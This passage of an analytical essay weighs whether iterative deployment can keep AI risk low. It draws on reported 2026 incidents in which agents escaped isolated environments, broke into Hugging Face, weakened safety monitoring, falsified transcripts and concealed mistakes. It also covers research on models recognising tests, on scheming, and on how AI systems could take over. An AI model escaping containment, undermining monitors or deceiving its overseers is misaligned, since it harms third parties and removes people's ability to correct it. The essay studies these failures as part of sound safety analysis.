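The safeguards that OpenAI had built for its long-running model might have helped, but the company deliberately left them off during the tests, according to its first notice of the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over a hundred times rarer. The result is preliminary and OpenAI's own, but if it is right, the company already had much of the fix and had not applied it to some of its most dangerous work. METR's investigation did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's planned fixes, so we have only OpenAI's own account of those.

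### Detection since July

OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July tests, the Spanish-language site Diario TI reported. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now monitors every test and reinforcement learning run involving a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. For much of its other work, simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then review the model's reasoning and actions, and AI investigators reconstruct the most worrying cases and decide whether to alert a person.

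OpenAI replayed the July records to see whether this system would have helped. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of July to make the monitors in its own investigation better at recognising such behaviour. If the new system benefited from that work, the replay is weaker evidence that it would catch a failure OpenAI hadn't already studied.

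The 20 September incident is better evidence because it was a new event. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in. The company has become much better at noticing this sort of failure.

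OpenAI has had less success at preventing failures than at detecting them. After two months of work on isolation, a model again reached the internet from a closed environment. In October, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in two incidents, Business Today reported. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine. Quick detection can make up for weak containment only if people still have time to act after the alert.

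Under OpenAI's targets, an agent could act for up to 90 minutes before anyone stopped it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checking its main training runs and internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes. Under its August plan, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would have been fast enough in July, but a more capable agent might do its damage sooner.

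Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but they show that some agents were trying to mislead the people or systems checking their work.

The record tends to make recent detection look faster than it is, because a failure enters it only after someone finds it. Suppose the monitors missed another failure that began on 20 September, and news of it took as long to come out as news of the Medicare access took to reach the government. Nobody outside the company would hear of it until 13 December. A table made in November would include the failure that the monitors caught in 15 minutes but omit this one. We could compare the summer fairly with the autumn only after slow discoveries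 from both periods had had time to appear.

### Catching and fixing misalignment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes this kind of trial and error as the main strategy for aligning early AGI. The developer trains a model and examines it with many methods, such as reading its internal activity or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer repeats this until the warning signs stop, and continues to monitor the model after release.

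The strategy depends on two hypotheses, that the process will reach a model without warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The essay does not claim certainty about either. Its early example is Claude 3.7, which cheated on coding tasks during training until Anthropic partly corrected the problem.

How much a clean result means depends on how often training produces an aligned model in the first place. Suppose that the tests catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

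(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 4.8%

But if only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, it is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49%

The same tests give good reassurance in one case and very little in the other. A developer doesn't know which case it is in, but many failed attempts before the first pass suggest that the tests give little reassurance.

Repeated testing can also weaken the tests, because a developer that keeps changing its training until a model passes may select a model that evades them. The essay suggests that a developer with many good and varied testing methods might safely repeat this process thousands of times, whereas with only two or three methods a handful of attempts could be too many. The kind of repair therefore matters. Removing the reward that taught a model to cheat leaves the tests as informative as before, but training the model until a particular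 monitor stops flagging it may make them less informative.

Anthropic's essay reports that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. The failures of 2026 mostly fit this pattern, since OpenAI later found the behaviour in its own records. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because misalignment that no test can catch would not show up in the record until it did harm.

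The strategy is meant only for AI systems about as capable as human experts. The essay predicts that both hypotheses will start to fail for systems that reason much better than people do, and expresses the hope that AI systems doing research will by then be helping to solve the problem. Anyone who relies on the strategy for a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe must also believe that this handover will go well.

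### Known failures and unknown ones

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI agents that carry out research, mitigated all ten failures they targeted. This is encouraging for iterative deployment because developers might keep up with faster releases if AI can do much of the repair work. But ten is a small number. Even if the ten were a random sample of known failures, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 74%, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

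A larger study would still leave out the failures that nobody has discovered. The correction rate, c, depends on those failures too, because it is the product of three shares:

c = k · f · h

Here *k* is the share of the hazard that comes from faults the developers know about, *f* is the share of that known hazard they fix, and *h* is the share of the fixed hazard that stays fixed on the next system. The Anthropic study gives evidence about *f*. If *f* and *h* were both 100%, *c* would equal *k*, and the study doesn't measure *k*.

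Suppose, as before, that the hazard would grow by half with each step. If the developers know about 60% of it and fix all of that permanently, the risk falls by 40% each time. If they know about only 30%, the risk rises by 5% each time. In both cases they have fixed every problem they know about, so the list of repairs could look equally complete. Similarly, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended), but we can't tell from this how many it has not observed.

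Developers have some ways to estimate how many failures they miss. When OpenAI's first-stage classifiers pass traffic as harmless, OpenAI still sends a random 5% of it to the next stage for review. If the reviewers found three serious cases in that sample, there would probably be about 60 in all the traffic the classifiers passed. This estimate leaves out cases that the reviewers also miss. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

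Two teams could also search the same model independently to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 25, with 10 faults on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which would make 50 in total. Together the teams have found 35, leaving about 15. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But if some faults are hard for anyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low. These are the faults that matter most if a capable AI is trying to hide them.

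Anthropic's essay suggests another check, in which one group deliberately trains a misaligned model and tries to get it past the tests. If the model gets through, the tests are inadequate. Catching it is some evidence that the tests work, but a fault that arises naturally might look quite different from one that researchers thought to plant.

Releasing a model can reveal failures that all these methods miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes using AI models to look for such failures by studying how users respond. This could raise *k* for faults that annoy or surprise users. It would raise *k* less for faults in agents that work in the background, because their users may see only the finished result.

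### Failures before public release

Apart from the flattery in GPT-4o, most of the failures described above happened in training, testing or internal use. This somewhat supports iterative deployment in the broad sense, which counts internal use as a step. The long-running model's faults appeared while few people had access to it, and OpenAI could shut it off. But these failures do not show that developers had to release the models to the public to find them.

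A company can harm outsiders with a model it never releases. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to sell. Some tests also require developers to turn safeguards off, so the risk may be especially high before release.

The same facts suggest that companies could make an easy improvement by applying what they learn from their public products to their research, without waiting for another release. OpenAI's replay suggests that if its monitors had been running in July, staff would have had more than a day to stop the agents. The problem was that the monitors weren't running, which is easier to fix than a fault that no monitor can recognise.

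### What other companies could learn

Other companies can learn from one company's failure only if they hear about it in time. After OpenAI's first notice on 21 July, executives at other AI companies asked for more details, but OpenAI gave no date for its full report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, five weeks after the notice. If Anthropic had found and published its earliest test breach in April, OpenAI would have had at least ten weeks to check its own test environments before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI might not have acted on the warning, since it did not act effectively on what its own staff saw in May.

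Outsiders have also published failures before the developer did. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

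On 16 September, OpenAI described six more incidents and a new procedure for reporting such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before. The incidents included models concealing mistakes or inventing missing data, and one model writing itself instructions to ignore messages from its developer. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer.

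If these deadlines had applied when staff saw the message board on 26 May, other companies would have heard about it by 3 June on the six-day track or 11 June on the 12-day track, at least four weeks before the break-in. But someone would have had to flag the case, and the staff who saw it may not have realised that it mattered. OpenAI also allows the most time for incidents that affect third parties, such as the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. It makes sense to hold back details until the victim has closed its security holes, but a short early warning would often be possible, and OpenAI says it may issue one.

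The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed explains how. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and updates every four weeks. They must also send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

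These rules do little to help companies learn from one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the EU code go to the authorities, not the public, and that misalignment without measurable harm doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Precursors often cause no measurable harm. For example, if an agent leaves a note for another agent, nobody is hurt, and the developer may not have to tell anyone about it.

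The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, has a similar gap. It would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the bill would apply only to events outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but that break-in began in a structured test, so a developer might not have to report another like it.

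Legal deadlines also tend to start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they can shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure but do not speed up discovery. A company that monitors its models less will have fewer incidents to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations. A log that included harmless cases would let other developers look for the same fault in their own models. It would also show how many warnings each company had received before a serious failure. At present, outsiders usually learn this only afterwards, if the company chooses to tell them.

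## Failures that come too late to learn from

OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice some of their failures in 2025 and 2026, but they could still repair the faults once they knew about them. Learning from small failures cannot prevent a catastrophe if the warning arrives too late to use, or never arrives. This could happen with three kinds of fault:

- An *unnoticed fault* is already present, but nobody able to fix it knows about it.
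- A *threshold fault* appears only when AI passes a certain level of capability.
- A *lockout fault* disables the means of correction, as when a bad software update stops a device from receiving further updates.

Better monitoring shortens the time a fault goes unnoticed. But it gives no information about a threshold fault until the threshold is reached, and a lockout fault may disable the monitoring itself.

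### What delay adds to the risk

Suppose that each step introduces new faults, which carry a risk *h* of catastrophe at that step. (Here *h* is an amount of risk, not the share of fixes that last.) If developers remove these faults before the next step, they contribute nothing more. If the faults stay for L steps and their risk grows by a factor g each time, they contribute

h + hg + hg² + ... + hg^(L−1) = h(g^L − 1)/(g − 1)

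If g is 1, the risk doesn't grow and the sum is h times L. The table uses an h of 0.02% and a g of 1.5. It includes all the risk that faults from 50 steps add before developers remove them.

| Lag in steps (L) | Risk from one step's faults | Total for 50 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 0.99% | 39% |

With a lag of four steps, the total is 7.8%, nearly eight times as high as with a lag of one. If the risk did not grow while the faults went unnoticed, a lag of four would give about 3.9%, so growth accounts for half of the total.

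Even when the average lag is short, most of the danger can come from a few faults that take a long time to fix. Suppose developers remove nine in ten faults after one step and the tenth after eight. The average lag is 1.7 steps, and if every fault took that long, the total risk would be about 2%. It is actually about 5.7%, and the slow tenth of the faults contributes roughly 85% of that. Anyone judging whether detection is fast enough should therefore look at the slowest cases.

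### Faults that have not appeared yet

A threshold fault causes no failures before the threshold, so the correction rate until then is zero, however good the developer's process is. This limits how far learning from release can lower an estimate. If threshold faults make up a tenth of the danger and give no warning, someone who thinks uncorrected AI carries a 20% risk could not get below 2% this way, even if developers fixed every other fault.

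A threshold fault does not have to be disastrous when it first appears. For example, OpenAI could still switch off its long-running model when it kept trying to get round restrictions, which earlier models had not done. Developers' chance to learn depends on the gap between the level of capability at which the fault first shows and the level at which nobody could recover from it. A wide gap gives them several steps in which to learn, but if there is no gap, the first sign of the fault is the catastrophe. Every threshold fault recorded so far had a gap, but this is weak evidence about the next one, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence.

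A *critical try* is a step at which failure would prevent any further attempt. People who disagree about the risk from AI often disagree about whether developers will face one and how well earlier steps can prepare them for it.

### Why trial and error might run out

Bostrom (2002) made an early version of the argument about extreme risks in general. *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom observed that people learned to deal with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because such disasters happened many times and left survivors. People cannot learn to prevent existential disasters this way, so they must foresee them.

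His first man-made example is the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not settle this by experiment, so they relied on calculations, which indicated that it would not. They got this right the first time because they had a good theory of the reactions.

Bostrom's argument does not count against iterative deployment by itself, because its defenders want to learn from small failures and not from existential disasters. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) argues that the small failures will not teach developers enough. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

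1. Developers can train an AI by trial and error only while its mistakes are survivable.
2. Its good behaviour must therefore carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, which differ greatly.
3. Some problems will not appear under safe conditions, or will come back after an early fix.
4. A rapid gain in capability may bring out many of these problems at about the same time.
5. If the AI is then able to kill everyone and is not aligned, nobody gets another try.

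He grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and he thinks researchers could solve the problem in a century if they had unlimited retries. He would settle for an AI that could carry out some hugely powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold fault is an AI's decision to overthrow its developers. An AI does not really face this decision until it expects to succeed. Developers could stage a similar choice for a weaker model and train it to choose well, but he expects this to produce narrow fixes that would fail in a much more capable system.

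Yudkowsky also roughly guesses how many problems will come late. At some point, AI systems may start behaving well in order to mislead the people checking them. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems. Half of them would then first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. But this is a guess about the order, and it doesn't account for how dangerous each problem is. Systems may also attempt deception long before they are any good at it.

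Developers could try to produce problems in the laboratory before they would otherwise appear. According to Yudkowsky, this would help if they correctly predicted the problems, created them in a weaker system, and found solutions that also worked on the more powerful one. He doubts that they could do all three for every dangerous problem. Researchers have begun this work, for example by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether tests detect them.

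His main historical evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once humans became capable enough, they invented contraception, which breaks the link between what people want and what selection favoured. This happened late and very quickly by evolutionary standards, and it is a real example of behaviour changing as capability grew. However, nobody was checking evolving humans for faults and correcting them, as AI developers can with their systems, so the example is weaker evidence about what happens when somebody is trying to keep a system behaving as intended.

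### How a design process can miss its own failures

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from ordinary engineering, where people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argued that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives. Most of the danger therefore lies in the cases where it does not work. This is a good reason to study those cases, but it gives no estimate of *w*, the probability that the loop works in the earlier formula for confidence in correction.

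Wentworth described ways for the process to fail without either of the two already familiar causes, a sudden jump in capability or an AI that behaves well in order to deceive people.

Developers may hide problems from themselves. In Wentworth's example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting its errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training models on human ratings works the same way. It rewards answers that look good to the raters, including answers whose mistakes the raters systematically overlook. Some problems get fixed, but the ones that remain are harder to see. This can happen with a weak model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

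Organisations hide problems from themselves all the time. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this habit only because it was hard to wipe everyone out with the abilities of the 20th century.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly and people share the plans, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its worst effects on health and behaviour became clear only after decades of wide use, and a laboratory trial of the fuel would not have revealed them.

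An AI adviser could suggest the right questions, but someone would still have to judge its advice. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. He could find out by making some of the powder himself, but that would be dangerous.

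The last mechanism, which Wentworth takes from Christiano, is that trial and error improves whatever people measure. A campaigner can discover by experiment how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote is easy to observe, but can't find out that way whether Alice would create the society Bob wants. If people use powerful AI to pursue easy measures such as votes, profits or reported crimes, they may end up with AI that is very good at making things look fine. This would be a slow lockout fault, in which people could gradually lose the ability to see what was wrong and there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that something had failed.

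Leaded petrol, by contrast, was not a lockout fault. It did enormous harm, but governments could still ban it once they accepted the evidence, and did. A defender of iterative deployment can accept very slow discovery if the damage stays limited and people keep the power to act. The defender's only good answer to a fault that would take away this power is to find it beforehand.

### What the space probes show

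Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. One common reply to his earlier essay was that developers could build in ways to correct a powerful AI after starting it. NASA did something similar with its Viking 1 lander. Nobody could travel to Mars to repair it, so engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio, and it worked there for six years.

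In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 Mars lander an update to make better use of its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers could have repaired many other faults by radio, but not one that cut the radio link.

His other example from NASA is the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage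 in weightlessness.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was. They understand the inside of a language model far less well than NASA understood fuel and valves. He also thinks the difference between an AI too weak to overpower humanity and one strong enough to do it is much greater than the difference between a vacuum chamber and space. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars can't show us whether to trust them with a billion, because an intelligent thief would return the ten.

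These examples show how correction can fail, but not how often it does, because Yudkowsky chose two probes that were lost. Viking 1 also supports the other side, because it shows that a project with only one attempt can succeed if the people running it understand it well enough. It landed safely on the first attempt, on a planet where NASA had never landed anything, and far outlasted its planned 90 days on the surface. The update that ended the mission was a human mistake that more thorough checking on Earth might have caught.

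### Learning before the critical try

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano expects these to show which methods work, much as they do in other fields.

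Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and found that it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. His most important point for iterative deployment was that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are competent at it. If so, developers would catch clumsy attempts, study them and have some chances to improve their methods before AI systems became skilled at deception.

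Marks also thought that companies might have to solve many alignment problems before they could sell their products. An electricity company can't use an AI to run its grid if the AI keeps doing unsafe things. He especially valued Christiano's point that the first AI able to attempt a takeover would be only just able to do so. Stories in which a vastly superhuman AI attacks without warning leave out the slightly weaker systems that would have come before it. Developers might have learned to align those systems and could use them to help defend against the stronger one.

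These are good reasons to expect some warning, but catching an attempt helps only if the fix does more than teach the model to hide its deception better. So Marks's argument supports careful use of early failures more than it supports the strong claim that the risk is already low.

Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water containing a deadly poison cannot learn from the mistake, but nearly all bottles of water are safe. People also get difficult things right the first time, as they did when they landed on the Moon after much practice in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed most of the descent and came within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

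Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that developers may not have a rehearsal like Apollo 10. The Moon was the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11, but an AI might recognize a rehearsal and behave differently as a result.

### Whether there must be a critical try

Carlsmith also tied the idea of a critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

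| Kind of advantage | When AI systems would have it | Carlsmith's view of the chances of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible and worth working for, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to hold others in check |
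| Short-term correlation | People could not recover if several AIs sought power at around the same time, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination would not be enough |
| Long-term correlation | People could not recover if several AIs sought power over a longer period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to deal with each AI |

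Suppose one AI agent escapes from a company and starts gaining power, and another does the same in a different country six months later. People might have contained the first by the time the second escaped. If the two escapes were a few days apart, people might lose control of both. Many systems are much more likely to misbehave in the same few days if they share a fault.

If people could prevent all four kinds of advantage, AI takeover attempts would keep failing, and developers could learn from them. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over alone. But he expects that, if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. His categories also leave out cases where people gradually hand over decisions and lose control without any AI having such an advantage, as in the scenario Wentworth took from Christiano.

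Other critics of Yudkowsky say that developers will get many tries. They argue that the first general AI systems were much too weak to overpower humanity and that capabilities have improved incrementally since, so developers will have tried to align many general systems before they build one that could defeat everyone. If that one ends in disaster, it will have been the last of many tries, and in their view calling it the "first" understates developers' experience.

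This is right about the number of tries, but it doesn't show how useful they will be. Yudkowsky compares the problem to starting a shoe company. The founder can redesign the shoe many times, but usually has only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Making a hundred good shoes is useful practice, but it doesn't test whether the founder can run a company. Similarly, developers may learn a great deal about weak models from building fifty of them, and still not have tested whether they can make a powerful one safe.

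Developers could also face several critical tries. Engineers who deflect an asteroid discovered ten years before impact could still fail to deflect the next one if it is only six months away, and that failure could kill everyone. Similarly, developers who succeed with the first AI able to take over could still fail with a much more capable successor.

### How much has to carry over

The discussion that followed *Irretrievability* in 2026 narrowed the disagreement. Yudkowsky's defenders complained that his critics kept arguing that developers can learn *something* before the critical try, when he was asking whether they can learn *enough*. One compared this to a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and a friend who replies that selling paintings brings in money. A critic answered that the essay gave no way to work out how much of the learning would carry over,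 so it could not show that too little would.

In the discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done with weaker systems can substantially reduce that probability. The size of the reduction, he said, depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the next ones. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the situation properly from then on. This fits the earlier formula for total risk, with the risk at each step depending partly on what developers learned before.

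The risk at the critical try depends on how much of what developers learned from weaker systems carries over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe at that try if nobody had learned anything beforehand, and that developers have learned to remove 99% of the danger in weaker systems. If half of this learning carries over, the risk is still about 25%. If 90% carries over, it is about 5.5%. To get down to 1%, about 99% has to carry over. Two people can therefore agree that developers will learn a great deal and still give very different estimates.

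Developers may not need their methods to keep working all the way to superintelligence if they can hand safety research to AI systems that will do it well. One participant thought most of the hope lay in this approach. But it replaces one large jump with a series of smaller ones, and people would be less and less able to check the later ones.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, gives rough odds that people could gradually make an AI accept correction reliably under favourable conditions. The imagined AI is about as capable as a large team of brilliant people. It mostly accepts human correction but has learned a slightly flawed idea of what that means. Experts can read its reasoning, inspect its internal activity and set traps for it, and the person in charge is wise and cautious.

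The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in capability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what to aim for. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11%

The essay concludes that success is unlikely but possible, whereas Wentworth is sure that the approach would fail. On either view, the approach is far from low-risk. Halving the probability of each of the three dangers would raise the chance of success to only about 43%. For a 99% chance of success, each danger would need a probability of about one in 300.

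Wentworth objected to the evidence such a team would rely on. If developers reward an AI for reporting that it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, they reward convincing reports, and the AI may never have done any searching. The reply to Wentworth was that this is like teaching algebra. A pupil might pass one test by cheating or learning a few tricks, but a teacher has good reason to think that a pupil who passes many varied and difficult tests knows algebra. Wentworth answered that, in practice, people who rely on such indirect evidence usually turn out to be measuring something other than what they thought.

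### Models that recognise tests

The algebra comparison works less well if the pupil behaves differently during tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked at covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tried them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 environments.

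The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that training can carry over to new situations, and it favours Christiano and Marks. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited this reasoning, they found that models acted covertly less often if it treated the situation as a test than if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

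Even a model that recognises most but not all of its tests could make a real problem look small. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 4% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.4%. If it never mistook real use for a test, it would misbehave 4% of the time there, ten times the measured rate.

In 2025, models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts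 from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

Anthropic's success with this is encouraging because it means that developers can do more than watch what a model does. They can try to make it less aware of being in a test and see what changes, which can expose faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. This depends on finding the right internal activity, though, and may become harder if a more capable model has several internal representations of the suspicion that it is being tested.

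The failures of 2026 give some support to Marks's expectation that bad behaviour will be clumsy at first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could not hide the break-in, though better deceivers may have escaped notice.

All these results concern models that could not have taken over the world. The Apollo and OpenAI study also tested whether training carried over to new situations for the same model. Yudkowsky and Marks disagree mainly about whether methods will carry over to much more capable models, and the study provides only indirect evidence about that.

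### What would favour each side

Researchers could test this more directly by developing a safety method on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next few. A method that kept 99% of its effect with each new generation would retain about 95% after five, while one that kept 90% each time would retain only about 59%. Developers would normally improve the method along the way, but leaving it alone would show how much of what they learned from one generation was still useful in later ones.

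Before training a more capable model, researchers could also write down which new kinds of misbehaviour they expect and what the first signs will look like. If they kept predicting the important ones correctly, and the first signs kept appearing while the damage was small, Yudkowsky's worry about threshold faults would be somewhat less convincing. His view would become more plausible if each generation brought serious surprises that earlier models had shown no sign of, or if models improved at recognising tests faster than researchers learned to stop them from doing so.

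A long run of good results would justify more confidence about the next model than about one many generations later. To extend that confidence to later models, researchers would need to understand why a safety method works and when to expect it to fail. The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb had that kind of understanding, which let them rule out a disaster they could not test for beforehand.

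## Failures that share a cause

If each of 50 steps carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9%, but only if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the others. AI releases are rarely independent. A company usually builds its next model with the methods it used for the last one, and its rivals train theirs on much of the same text. One mistaken belief about how training works could therefore cause many releases, or several safeguards, to fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

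Dependence between failures can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how many things have to go wrong. Suppose that any one failure is fatal and that each of 50 steps, judged in advance, has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the steps are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is about 4.9%. If a single unknown fact makes all the steps safe or all of them fatal, the total is only 0.1%. But if a catastrophe can happen only when three safeguards fail at the same time, anything that makes them fail together makes it more likely.

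### An unknown fact behind every step

Suppose there is a 1% chance that we live in a dangerous world, where every step carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that otherwise there is no risk. The risk at the first step is again 0.1%. Over 50 steps, the total risk is just under 1%, because a dangerous world would almost certainly have ended in catastrophe by then.

In this example a clean record is strong evidence. A dangerous world would get through 20 steps only about 12% of the time, so after 20 clean steps the chance that we live in one is

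(0.01 × 0.9^20) / (0.01 × 0.9^20 + 0.99) = 0.12%

The estimate has fallen from 1% to about 0.12%, which happens to match the sceptical forecasters' median in 2023. An optimist could fairly say that a good track record should lower the estimate in this way.

But if AI becomes dangerous only above a level of capability that the first 20 steps did not reach, those steps would have gone well in either world, and the chance of a dangerous world is still 1%. Two people can start with the same beliefs, look at the same record and reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight, because they disagree about whether the record could have shown the danger.

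Someone unsure about this could split the 1% evenly between a danger present from the start and one that comes late. After 20 clean steps, the combined chance falls to about 0.56%, and roughly nine tenths of that is the late danger. More clean steps below the threshold would never bring it much under 0.5%. To justify a total below 0.1%, this person would need another reason to think a late danger very unlikely.

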